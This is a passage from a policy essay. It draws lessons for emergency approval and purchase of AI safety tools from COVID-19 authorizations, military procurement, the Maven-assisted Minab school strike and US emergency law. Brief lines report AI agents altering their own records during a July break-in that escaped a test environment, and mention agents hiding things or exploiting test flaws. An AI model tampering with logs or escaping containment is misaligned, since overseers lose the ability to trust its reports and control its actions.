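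But rationing doesn't by itself make early use reversible. Suppose 10 of 100 hospitals get the repair agent. The expected benefit falls from 240 to 24 and, if withdrawal doesn't help, the expected harm falls from 400 to 40. The rule still favours waiting, because benefit and harm have shrunk by the same proportion.

Rationing changes the answer if officials can watch ten hospitals more closely than a hundred. If they catch faults early enough to avoid half the harm, the expected harm falls to 20 and they should act. What they learn also helps them decide about the other 90, a benefit the rule leaves out. A mistake at ten hospitals is also easier to survive, since nearby hospitals can take their patients.

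Officials would need more than a limit on numbers to make early use reversible. The company should run the model on its own servers so that it can cut off access. The agent should have access only to the systems it is repairing, someone should read its logs every day, and the hospital would need the tested way of undoing repairs described earlier. The permission should also expire. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that withdrawing an approved drug has proved difficult and disruptive, and propose a one- or two-year emergency licence that lapses or becomes an ordinary approval, depending on the evidence collected in the meantime.

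One drawback of rationing is that attackers could move to the 90 hospitals without the agent, and officials would have to explain to those hospitals why they must wait. Rationing also works only if the first users can't pass the system on. A company can limit how many hospitals log in to a model on its servers, but once it gives even one user an open model, that user can share copies with others, who can share it further.

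## What pandemic authorizations show about speed and safety

The hospital calculations used invented numbers, but there is real data from the COVID-19 pandemic. The FDA authorized hundreds of products for emergency use within two years, and researchers later found out how well many of them worked. Under Section 564, the agency authorized vaccines that prevented about 95% of COVID-19 illness, but also a malaria drug that turned out not to help COVID-19 patients. It even allowed companies to sell some tests without authorization.

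### Where the vaccines' speed came from

The FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 11, 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Moderna's followed a week later. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop.

The evidence for the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines was strong even by non-emergency standards. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled 43,548 people and randomly assigned them to get the vaccine or a salt-water injection. The survey *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports 8 cases of COVID-19 among 17,411 vaccinated people and 162 among 17,511 in the comparison group, a reduction of 95%. *mRNA-Based Vaccine for COVID-19* reports that Moderna's trial of 30,000 people found 94.1% efficacy.

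Section 564 requires only that a product "may be effective", so it would have allowed much weaker evidence than the FDA sought. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the FDA told vaccine companies that it wanted "clear and compelling" results from phase 3 trials, the large final trials that ordinary approval also relies on. The FDA's main concession was to accept a shorter follow-up. The companies had monitored participants for a median of two months after the second dose, whereas an application for full approval typically covers at least six months. Most side effects of vaccines appear within six weeks.

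Pfizer's vaccine got full approval in August 2021, a little over eight months after its emergency authorization. That interval is a rough measure of the time the emergency route saved, and it is much shorter than the gap between eleven months and four years.

Most of the rest came from the companies' own planning and from Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments that had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Companies normally finish one stage of testing before they pay for the next, but every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before completing phase 1. One company told GAO that it reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks before moving on, when it might normally spend six months. Some companies ran animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on studies of earlier vaccines built in the same way.

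Overlapping the stages mostly risked money, because a bad early result could make the next trial worthless. All six companies in the programme still tested their vaccines on a small group before giving them to thousands of people.

The government took a similar gamble on manufacturing by helping to pay for large-scale production while the trials were still running, knowing that it might have to throw the doses away. It backed several types of vaccine in case one type failed, and it used the Defense Production Act to put 18 of the companies' supply contracts ahead of other orders. Even so, manufacturers had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, short of the programme's goal of 300 million.

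Very little of this depended on lowering the standard of evidence. For the hospital repair agent, the government could similarly build the test systems, train technicians and prepare the installation while testers were still working, so that hospitals could switch on the tool the day good results arrived. If the results were bad, the government would have wasted some money.

Early authorization did have a scientific drawback. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that volunteers in the placebo groups got the vaccines once they were available, which ended any long-term blinded comparison. Rare side effects had to be detected through monitoring. By January 2021, doctors had reported severe allergic reactions at a rate of 11.1 per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. In April, officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after six cases of a rare clotting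 disorder among about 6.8 million doses. A trial of 40,000 people would probably have missed a side effect that rare.

### A drug authorized on thin evidence

On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorized the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for hospitalized COVID-19 patients who couldn't join a clinical trial. In a memorandum that June, the agency described what it had known when it authorized them (FDA (2020)). The drugs acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients described improvement but didn't specify the comparison group. A French study of 20 patients found that virus levels fell, but the researchers hadn't assigned treatments at random.

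Nobody had shown that the drugs kept patients alive. The FDA reasoned that lower virus levels might predict recovery, and that doctors knew the side effects from the drugs' long use against malaria, lupus and arthritis. Many doctors were already prescribing the drugs for COVID-19.

Within eleven weeks, new evidence had undermined the case for hydroxychloroquine. FDA scientists recalculated the dose and concluded that too little of the drug would reach the lungs to stop the virus, while a dose that might work would be too toxic. A randomized trial with 150 patients found no difference in how quickly the virus cleared. RECOVERY, a large British trial, randomly assigned 1,542 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,132 to usual care. Within 28 days, 25.7% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 23.5% of the usual-care group had died. The difference could have been chance, but the results ruled out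 any meaningful reduction in deaths.

The investigators announced this on June 5, and the FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, 79 days after issuing it. That is quick for a government agency, but the decisive evidence came from a trial in another country because the monitoring attached to the authorization had barely worked.

Doctors who used hydroxychloroquine under the authorization had to report each patient's outcome through an online form. The national stockpile sent out about 2.4 million courses of the drug, and by late May the government had outcomes for 1,763 patients. It didn't know how many courses had reached hospitals. Of the 1,763 patients, 31.7% had died, but without a comparison group the government couldn't tell from this figure whether the drug had helped them, harmed them or done nothing.

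The FDA also resisted political pressure to reverse its decision. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, acknowledged to a House Select Subcommittee with a Democratic majority that White House adviser Peter Navarro had inappropriately pressed him to reissue the authorization.

### Antibody tests sold without review

An antibody test looks for signs of past infection in a person's blood. On March 16, 2020, the FDA said it wouldn't object if companies sold these tests without an emergency use authorization (EUA), as long as they checked the tests' accuracy themselves, notified the agency and labelled the tests properly. Shah and Shuren explained in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that researchers needed the tests to study how far the virus had spread, and that the risk seemed low because the tests weren't supposed to be used to diagnose current infections. The agency also intended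 to limit their use to expert laboratories.

By the end of April, 164 commercial tests were on the market under this policy, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). The FDA had authorized only 12 antibody tests by early May. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) reports that some sellers had previously marketed scar lotions or "male enhancement powder". The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing that they would diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, meaning that the test would give a negative result for 97% of people who had never been infected, but the true figure was close to 20%.

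The FDA listed the unreviewed tests on its website, which made them look approved. Politicians had talked about antibody testing as a way to reopen the economy, so many people took a positive result as proof that they were immune. The agency had judged the tests' risk based on the use it intended, which did not include proving immunity.

In April 2020 the FDA arranged for the National Cancer Institute to test the antibody tests independently. On May 4 it told commercial manufacturers to apply for an EUA within ten business days, and it set minimum accuracy levels. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the EUA requests for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. By July 2021 it had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from its list, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022). Two senior officials, one of whom had helped explain the original policy, later conceded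 that the agency had moved too quickly, according to CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021).

Even a test that met the new standard could mislead. The standard required tests to detect at least 90% of past infections and to return a negative result for at least 95% of people who had never been infected. If 50 people in a town of 1,000 have had the virus, a test that just meets the standard will find 45 of them but also wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the positive results will be false. A monitoring tool that looks for rare misbehaviour by AI agents has the same problem, and staff who have seen dozens of false alarms may dismiss a real one.

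### When emergency rules slowed testing

The FDA reviewed antibody tests too little, but its emergency rules delayed the tests for current infection that the country needed first. *Early Development and Regulation of Diagnostic Testing for COVID-19* (Sarata, 2021) explains that in normal times the FDA generally lets a laboratory develop and use its own test without review. After the health secretary declared an emergency for COVID-19 tests on February 4, 2020, manufacturers of test kits had a faster route to market, but laboratories needed an EUA before they could use their own tests for the new virus on patients.

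The agency had a reason for this. If a test wrongly clears someone with an infectious disease, that person may infect many others. But for most of February only one test was authorized, and it didn't work properly.

That test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the FDA authorized it a day after receiving the complete application. Within a week, state and local laboratories reported that it was giving unusable results. An FDA official who visited the CDC concluded that the design was sound but that the kits had become contaminated during manufacturing. On February 21, the FDA learned that only seven public laboratories were testing patients, not the dozens it had assumed.

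Other laboratories could have applied for their own authorizations, but many didn't know that. They also needed samples of the virus to prove that their tests worked, and few could get them. In a survey by the HHS Office of Inspector General, 77% of the developers who had looked for samples had trouble getting them.

On February 29, five days after an association of public laboratories asked for help, the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before they applied for emergency authorization, as long as they applied within 15 business days. Seven did so in the first week, and 245 had done so by May 11. Two industry groups told GAO that the original rules may have held back the national response.

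Letting laboratories start testing first also carried risks. The FDA later analysed 125 applications for laboratory-developed tests and found design or validation problems in 82. Some patients may have received wrong results for weeks or months before anyone corrected the tests. The inspector general couldn't determine the effect on public health. The February 29 decision still looks easier to defend than the antibody policy, because an imperfect test in March 2020 may have been much better than none.

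The emergency route also became backlogged. By the end of 2021 the FDA had received nearly 3,400 requests for COVID-19 tests, many of them from developers who had never dealt with the agency. Its average decision time rose from 3 days in March 2020 to 65 days in December 2021, even though it had tripled the number of staff working on these requests, to 180. Reviews of other diagnostic devices fell behind. By September 2021 the FDA had authorized more than 400 tests and collection devices, but laboratories were still using 370 tests it hadn't reviewed. The agency had no policy for deciding when to end the exception that allowed this.

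Fast-track powers for AI could easily repeat the February mistake. If Congress copied the testing rules and required an emergency authorization for every tool used against a declared cyber threat, a safety filter that needs no approval today might have to wait for one. A law could prevent this by stating that an emergency declaration never creates a new approval requirement.

Preparation would help with the queue. Many test developers found the FDA's application templates useful, and the agency concluded that it should write templates for different kinds of germ before the next emergency. For AI repair tools, officials could write the application form and build the systems with planted flaws now. They should also decide whose applications to read first. The FDA initially reviewed every application, including many poor ones, and didn't start setting priorities until May 2020.

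### Software that predicts which patients will get worse

Hospitals also used AI to decide which COVID-19 patients needed the closest attention. In 2020 the FDA issued an EUA for CLEWICU, a program that estimates which intensive care patients are likely to develop respiratory failure or dangerously unstable circulation. Its maker, CLEW Medical, obtained ordinary clearance for the circulation predictions in early 2021. So software could move from emergency authorization to normal review, as vaccines did.

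Epic's Deterioration Index, a much more widely used program, never went through the FDA's emergency route. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had built it before the pandemic, and dozens of hospitals began using it for COVID-19 patients before anyone had published evidence that it worked for those patients.

Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the index on 392 of their own patients in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (2021). Given one patient who got much worse and one who didn't, the index scored the first higher about 79% of the time. At a high cut-off, 74% of the patients it flagged deteriorated, but it flagged only 39% of all those who deteriorated. A doctor could use such a score as one more reason to check on someone, but relying on it to decide who was safe would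 have been dangerous.

Epic's separate program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did worse. Wong and colleagues, also at Michigan, found in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. The hospital had already switched the alerts off in April 2020, because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the program was raising too many false alarms. It did not need a regulator's permission to do that, but its staff had to notice the problem first.

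Two large reviews suggest that these problems were common. *Prediction Models for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Covid-19* (Wynants and colleagues), a running review in the *BMJ*, had assessed 606 models, or tests of models, by its last update in 2022. These models forecast who would fall ill or how patients would fare. The review rated 545 at high risk of bias and only 29 at low risk. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts and colleagues, 2021) covered AI that read chest scans. It found 2,212 papers, examined 62 in detail and judged none of the models fit for use with patients.

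Many of the faults were in the data. Some developers compared scans of adults with COVID-19 to scans of young children without it, so a model could score well by learning to tell adults from children. These old results don't show how well today's medical AI performs. But a more capable model can still exploit a flaw like this in its test, and might do it better.

Oversight of medical AI has changed since then, in both directions:

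- In September 2022 the FDA issued guidance stating that software which analyses patient data to raise an alarm about a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, is a medical device. In April 2024 it authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool that helps doctors diagnose and predict sepsis.
- Final guidance from December 2024 lets a company get approval in advance for specified future changes to an AI device. A similar rule would suit updates to the hospital repair agent.
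- From January 2025, a federal rule required suppliers of certified health record software to tell hospitals how they had developed and tested their predictive tools. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping that requirement.
- In January 2026 the FDA loosened its 2022 guidance for some software that advises doctors.

### What AI safety measures have and lack

A handful of cases can't prove which safeguards mattered most. The results may have differed because the vaccines were good products and hydroxychloroquine was a bad one, which no procedure could have changed. But procedure affected how many people took hydroxychloroquine before doctors knew it was a bad product, and whether anyone kept count. The vaccines had a measurable outcome, randomized trials, independent review and working surveillance, and officials were willing to pause or revoke an authorization when the evidence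 changed. AI safety measures vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Condition | AI tool that repairs hospital software | Filter on a public model | Safeguard against a rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Yes: flaws fixed, systems broken | Partly: attacks blocked, harmless requests refused | Only stand-ins, such as staged attacks |
| Randomized evidence | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible for the stand-ins only |
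| Independent review | Possible, with no dedicated emergency reviewer | Voluntary, by a small federal centre | Voluntary, and limited by what testers can recognize |
| Monitoring after release | Possible if hospitals share logs | Mostly by the developer | Mostly by the developer |
| Ability to withdraw it | Good if each repair can be undone | Good on the developer's servers | Depends on whether the damage has already happened |

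Pfizer's trial could produce a result within months because COVID-19 was common enough to cause 170 cases among about 35,000 people. A safeguard meant to stop one engineered pandemic can't be tested by waiting for cases, so testers have to stage attacks and count how many get through. The number of blocked attacks is then a proxy for safety, much as virus levels were a proxy for survival. The French researchers measured a real change in virus levels, but patients didn't benefit.

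Randomized evidence should be easier to get for ordinary software than for medicines. Technology companies routinely show a new feature to a random group of users and compare their results with those of other users. If only ten of a hundred hospitals could have the repair agent at first, officials could choose them by lottery and compare them with the other ninety. A lottery would also be easier to explain to the hospitals that had to wait. But a trial in ten hospitals wouldn't reveal a rare fault. Attackers might also move from the protected hospitals to the others, which would make the agent look better than it was.

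The FDA borrowed the National Cancer Institute's laboratories for independent review, and the federal AI testing centre could similarly borrow specialists from other agencies. That would ease its staff shortage, but developers could still refuse to give the centre access.

In 2020, the FDA couldn't calculate the rate of heart problems from hydroxychloroquine because it didn't know how many people had taken the drug. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers has a large advantage because it can count every use. The difficulty is getting the company to examine its records and share what it finds. California and the EU require large developers to report certain serious incidents, but a government that authorized a safety tool in an emergency would also need routine figures, including how often the tool worked. It would need someone to check those figures, since some of OpenAI's agents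 altered their own records during the July break-in.

Officials can easily order a tool withdrawn. In June 2026 they showed that they are willing to act quickly against an AI model, but they were less willing to share their evidence. When the FDA revoked its authorization of hydroxychloroquine, it published a 12-page memorandum with the trial results, the dose calculations and the gaps in its own data. The letter that took Fable offline contained nothing comparable.

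## What wartime and crisis procurement shows about speed and results

The FDA can authorize a product's use, but someone still has to buy it, and in wars and pandemics governments relax their buying rules too. They order products before testing ends, skip competitions between suppliers or move some sellers to the front of the queue. Auditors and researchers have examined several of these purchases. The products often arrived quickly, but it was much harder to establish how much they helped.

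### Mine-resistant trucks

By July 2008, roadside bombs and similar devices caused about 75% of casualties in combat operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to GAO testimony to Congress (Sullivan 2009, *Defense Acquisitions*). The Pentagon responded by spending about $22.7 billion on more than 16,000 Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs), heavy armoured trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts from below.

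| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2005 | Marine commanders ask for better-protected vehicles |
| November 2006 | The Marine Corps orders the first 144 MRAPs, from one supplier |
| February 2007 | The first trucks arrive |
| March 2007 | Testing begins on trucks from a wider group of suppliers |
| May 2007 | The defense secretary makes the MRAP the Pentagon's most important purchase |
| October 2007 | The first units are ready to operate with MRAPs |
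| June 2008 | The main tests end |
| July 2009 | 13,848 MRAPs are in the two war zones |

The longest delay was in deciding what to buy. The Marine Corps first answered the commanders' request with Humvees that had extra armour, and 21 months passed before it ordered an MRAP under the programme. The first trucks arrived three months later. A faster purchasing route couldn't have saved much of the 21 months.

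Although Pentagon policy normally requires full testing before troops receive a vehicle, buyers ordered thousands of MRAPs before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. But they concentrated the early tests on whether the crew would survive an attack, and left longer endurance drives and rarer dangers such as lightning for later. The Marine Corps also started by buying only four trucks from each of nine companies. It dropped one company that couldn't deliver its test trucks on time and another whose trucks didn't meet the minimum requirements.

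Testers eventually rated every version of the MRAP as survivable, and most of the more than 300 soldiers surveyed were satisfied. But the trucks drove poorly off-road and in narrow streets, and having so many designs complicated repairs. The Pentagon had to buy an all-terrain version for Afghanistan. GAO found that this version performed well and arrived ahead of schedule, at an estimated cost of $12.5 billion. By 2016 the Pentagon had so many spare MRAPs that it was trying to sell them or give them to other countries, according to Defense News (2016).

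GAO's Sullivan attributed the programme's speed mainly to its modest requirements, which companies could meet with existing technology. The Pentagon also had nearly unlimited money for the trucks and gave their contracts the top priority rating under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Most purchases can't have those two advantages, because only a few programmes can go ahead of all the others.

### How many lives the trucks saved

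Officials credited the MRAP with saving thousands of lives. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2013) used restricted military data to examine whether Army units lost fewer people when they switched to better-protected vehicles.

Replacing light vehicles with medium-armoured ones saved lives in infantry units, at an estimated cost of $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life. The economists' preferred estimates fell below $7.5 million, their threshold for good value. The change did not reduce deaths in administrative and support units. Replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones such as the MRAP did not appreciably reduce deaths further, even though an MRAP cost about $600,000, roughly three times as much as a medium vehicle.

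According to *The MRAP*, the two economists also criticized the Pentagon for counting all the troops in every MRAP that came under attack as lives saved. By that method, a truck that carried seven soldiers through three bombings would count as 21 lives saved. This assumes that everyone on board would have died in any other vehicle, including an armoured Humvee.

Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* reported that the MRAP programme office objected to the economists' data. Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps science adviser who had pushed for the trucks, thought researchers should compare deaths per attack. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that new vehicles also change when, where and how attacks happen. If bombers switched from the trucks to soldiers on foot, for example, deaths per attack on a vehicle would fall while the unit lost just as many people.

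The economists' own approach also has a weakness, because if commanders sent MRAPs to the units in most danger, those units could suffer heavy losses even if the trucks were helping. The economists say their results hold across many versions of the analysis. They attributed the fall in deaths to less intense fighting, according to Breaking Defense (2012), though they still recommended MRAPs for the few units in the heaviest combat.

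The tests are good evidence that MRAPs protected the people inside, but it is still disputed whether they saved more lives than cheaper vehicles would have. A government buying AI repair agents for hospitals could face the same uncertainty. The agents might work well and still prevent fewer attacks than the same money spent on technicians to install patches. To find out, officials would have to compare the two during the purchase, because the data may be impossible to reconstruct later.

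### Counter-bomb projects and flexible contracts

The Pentagon also set up a separate organization in 2006, the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, to find ways of defeating roadside bombs, such as jammers, detectors and better training. It had received more than $18 billion by 2011. GAO reported in 2012 that the Pentagon still had no complete list of its counter-bomb projects and lacked goals for judging their overall results. Later that year, a GAO survey found 1,340 possible projects across the department. Without a complete list, officials couldn't easily tell when two teams were paying for the same thing, or move money from a failing project to a better one.

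"Other transaction" agreements are a quicker way to sign contracts, but they raise a similar problem. They are exempt from most federal purchasing rules, including many on competition and accounting, and they can attract technology companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeded, the Pentagon can move to production without holding another.

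GAO found that the Pentagon's spending on prototypes through other transaction agreements rose from $1.4 billion in fiscal year 2016 to $3.7 billion in 2018. In June 2025 the department used one to buy AI prototypes from OpenAI for up to $200 million. The agreements would be an obvious choice for buying AI tools in an emergency, but GAO reported in 2025 that the Pentagon needed better contracting data to assess how effective they were. A count of the prototypes that entered service and worked would be stronger evidence of effectiveness than the agreements' growing use, which shows that officials find them convenient.

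### Britain's VIP lane

In the spring of 2020, British hospitals were short of masks and gowns, and thousands of companies offered to supply them. Officials created a high-priority lane, which became known as the VIP lane, for offers that came through ministers, members of parliament, senior officials and health service leaders.

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, compared the results in November 2020. In the VIP lane, 47 of 493 suppliers (nearly 10%) won contracts, compared with 104 of 14,892 (0.7%) outside it. Suppliers in the lane were about 14 times as likely to win a contract.

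Some of that difference may reflect better offers, since a health official might have referred a manufacturer already known to be reliable. But a referral also depended on knowing the right people, and officials often didn't record who made it. The winning rate also doesn't measure the quality of the masks and gowns.

In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the government had broken its duty to treat suppliers equally, because officials had used the VIP lane to give some offers priority without an objective reason. The judge also found that the two VIP suppliers in the case would very likely have won their contracts anyway.

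The health department wrote off £8.7 billion of the £12.1 billion it spent on protective equipment in 2020–21. Of that loss, £4.7 billion came from a fall in prices after the panic. Another £2.6 billion was for items unsuitable for the health service, and the rest was for defective or surplus stock. These figures cover all suppliers, so they don't show whether the VIP lane wasted more than the ordinary route.

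In a separate case in October 2025, the High Court ordered PPE Medpro, a VIP supplier, to repay about £122 million because it had not shown that its surgical gowns had been sterilized using a properly validated process. The government had signed the contract more than five years earlier.

An agency looking for defensive AI tools during a major cyberattack could also receive thousands of offers and would need a way to rank them. The planted-flaw test suggested earlier would be a fairer first filter than a minister's referral, and probably a better one, because suppliers would have to show that their tools could find and repair a flaw.

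### Maven in the war on Iran

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, American forces used AI heavily to choose targets. They relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets and helps plan strikes. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven also used language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarize documents.

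O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, although the military had prepared many of the targets in advance.

On that first day, an American missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a figure of 182.

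The intended target was a Revolutionary Guard base next door. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base share one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. In December 2025 people appeared to be playing in the yard. These details come from a CNN investigation summarized by Xinhua, China's state news agency, in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026).

### Who or what made the mistake

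Early accounts blamed people rather than AI. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said analysts had missed both the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school. The sources thought Maven's AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, whereas this site had probably been on a list for years. Just Security reported that a preliminary military inquiry also pointed to outdated target data, and that officials considered an AI error unlikely.

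In July, CNN's sources said senior commanders had bypassed warnings in military databases that analysts needed to recheck old intelligence before anyone used it. The commanders did so for "expediency", Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. According to Xinhua's summary, Pentagon leaders had been pressing junior officers for targets. Analysts updated the most urgent ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and the information on some others was still ten years old.

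According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the Minab site years earlier, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems didn't share it.

Later reports suggested that Maven played a larger role in the strike. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed reliance on Maven among the causes, along with old intelligence and cuts to staff working to prevent civilian harm. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) summarized those findings. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

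Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Claude's part is also unclear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know whether Claude had played any role in this strike.

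The Pentagon has not released its findings on the Iran school strike. In March, Defense Secretary Hegseth said that American forces "never target civilians", and the military command running the war declined to comment on whether AI was involved (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The officer who led the investigation submitted a report in April. Lawmakers publicly demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon had not published it by November 26.

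These accounts are more compatible than they appear. If analysts left an old entry in the database and Maven used it, the program could have recommended the school while working as designed. Lawfare considers bad data the likely cause and warns that AI can spread such errors faster and more widely. Without the report, it is hardest to tell whether the officers who approved the strike were more confident in the target because Maven had suggested it.

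### What the strike shows about haste

Nothing made public so far suggests that officials waived a test to get Maven ready for the war, so the case is weak evidence about emergency authorization of new software. It is stronger evidence that people may drop ordinary checks when their superiors want results quickly, even with a warning in front of them. If CNN's sources are right, a tougher approval process for Maven wouldn't have helped unless it had also stopped commanders from using unverified targets.

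The strike also can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more common. That would require knowing how many of the roughly 13,000 targets US forces hit in the first month were wrong, and a comparable figure for a campaign without AI. Similar disasters happened long before Maven. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error.

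A slower campaign would have given analysts more time to check lower-priority sites. Software could also have helped, since Albergotti notes that an internet search might have revealed the school. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent such harm, so they don't get them. A buyer could have required Maven to search public records and block any target with outdated intelligence until an analyst had reviewed it.

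Lewis thinks the biggest risk is failing to check the results. The military normally follows a major strike with a detailed review of all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered that review for Minab, though a US official replied that the separate investigation had taken its place.

The Pentagon made Maven a permanent program in March, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that calls for a mandatory pause and an independent audit after serious civilian harm. This was a few weeks after the Minab strike, and the investigating officer had not yet submitted the report. The Pentagon may have had good reasons to keep using Maven, but it couldn't yet have known whether the program needed changes to prevent a similar strike.

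### What a government could buy in an AI emergency

Even when a contract is signed quickly, security approval can delay the product's use. The January strategy calls for new AI models to be in military use within 30 days of release, but approval routinely takes three to six months or longer, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). The Barrier Removal Board can clear obstacles one at a time, but Courtney notes that it doesn't create a standing route for one military service to accept another's tests. If the Air Force had certified an AI tool that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy might still have to start from scratch before using it on ships' turbines.

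In an AI emergency, existing defensive tools are the easiest things for a government to buy quickly. Officials could follow the MRAP programme by ordering small quantities from several suppliers, testing for the most dangerous failures first and placing large orders only for the tools that passed. For a hospital repair agent, the first test would be whether it could crash equipment that keeps patients alive. The government also fitted the MRAPs' radios itself at a single site. A central team could similarly adapt AI tools to common hospital systems, so that each hospital didn't have to do it alone.

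Outside evaluators are much harder to hire quickly. A contract may take a day to sign, but few people have the years of experience needed to tell whether an AI agent is hiding something. The understaffed federal testing centre could sign standing contracts with several research groups now and give each a small paid job, as the Marine Corps did with its truck suppliers. That would show which groups were competent and give their staff time to get security clearances, so that officials would only have to place an order in a crisis.

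Secure computing falls in between. A government can rent ordinary cloud servers within minutes, and it can add capacity fairly quickly at a data centre that already meets its security rules. A new facility for classified models or for containing an agent that tries to escape takes far longer, because engineers have to build it and testers have to attack it. The July break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test environment that OpenAI had presumably considered adequate. Reserving space in a proven facility before an emergency would be safer than setting up a new one during it.

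How quickly the government could get chips in an emergency depends mostly on who already has them. If Congress has kept the DPA's priority power in force, an order could move an agency ahead of a company waiting for the same shipment, but it couldn't increase the number of chips made that month. During the MRAP programme the Pentagon paid to expand steel and tyre production, but an advanced chip factory takes years to build, and most of the leading ones are in Taiwan, where an American order wouldn't apply. Borrowing time on chips already running in American data centres would be faster. Testers could then run thousands of attacks on a suspect model at once, provided the tests were already written.

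## Do emergency powers end, and can courts and legislatures check them?

Borrowed chips, skipped tests and emergency orders are supposed to be temporary. Supporters of fast-track approval for AI tools assume that ordinary review will eventually replace the emergency permission, and supporters of a power to stop a model assume that officials will lift the order once the danger has passed. Critics expect both the permissions and the orders to outlast the emergency. American law provides fifty years of evidence on this dispute.

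### The National Emergencies Act

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after senators discovered that four old emergencies were still in force, the earliest from 1933. Under the act, a president who declares an emergency can use more than 100 powers in other laws, but must name the ones he intends to use. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets them block transactions with foreign countries and people. Another law lets the government seize or shut down electronic devices, possibly including computers, but *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) says officials are unlikely to use it on AI.

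Each declaration lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. The president doesn't need Congress's agreement or any new evidence to renew it. About 50 emergencies were in force in early 2026. The oldest dates from November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran and took hostages. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the declaration.

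Under the original act, a simple majority in each house could end an emergency, and the president couldn't veto the decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress couldn't bypass the president in this way. Since 1985 Congress has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

Congress has ended only one emergency by joint resolution, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. President Biden signed the resolution, but he had already planned to end that emergency a month later. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency over the border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. The National Emergencies Act also requires Congress to consider every emergency every six months, but Congress ignored this duty for decades. In 2025 the House majority adopted a rule that paused the waiting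 period before members could force votes on Trump's tariff emergencies.

An old emergency isn't necessarily an abuse. Many of the 50 emergencies support sanctions that most of Congress favours, and suddenly ending the one on Iran could release property the government has frozen. But Congress could put those sanctions into ordinary law. Yearly renewal has become a way to keep useful powers, with little examination of whether an emergency still exists.

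### Why EUAs outlived the pandemic emergency

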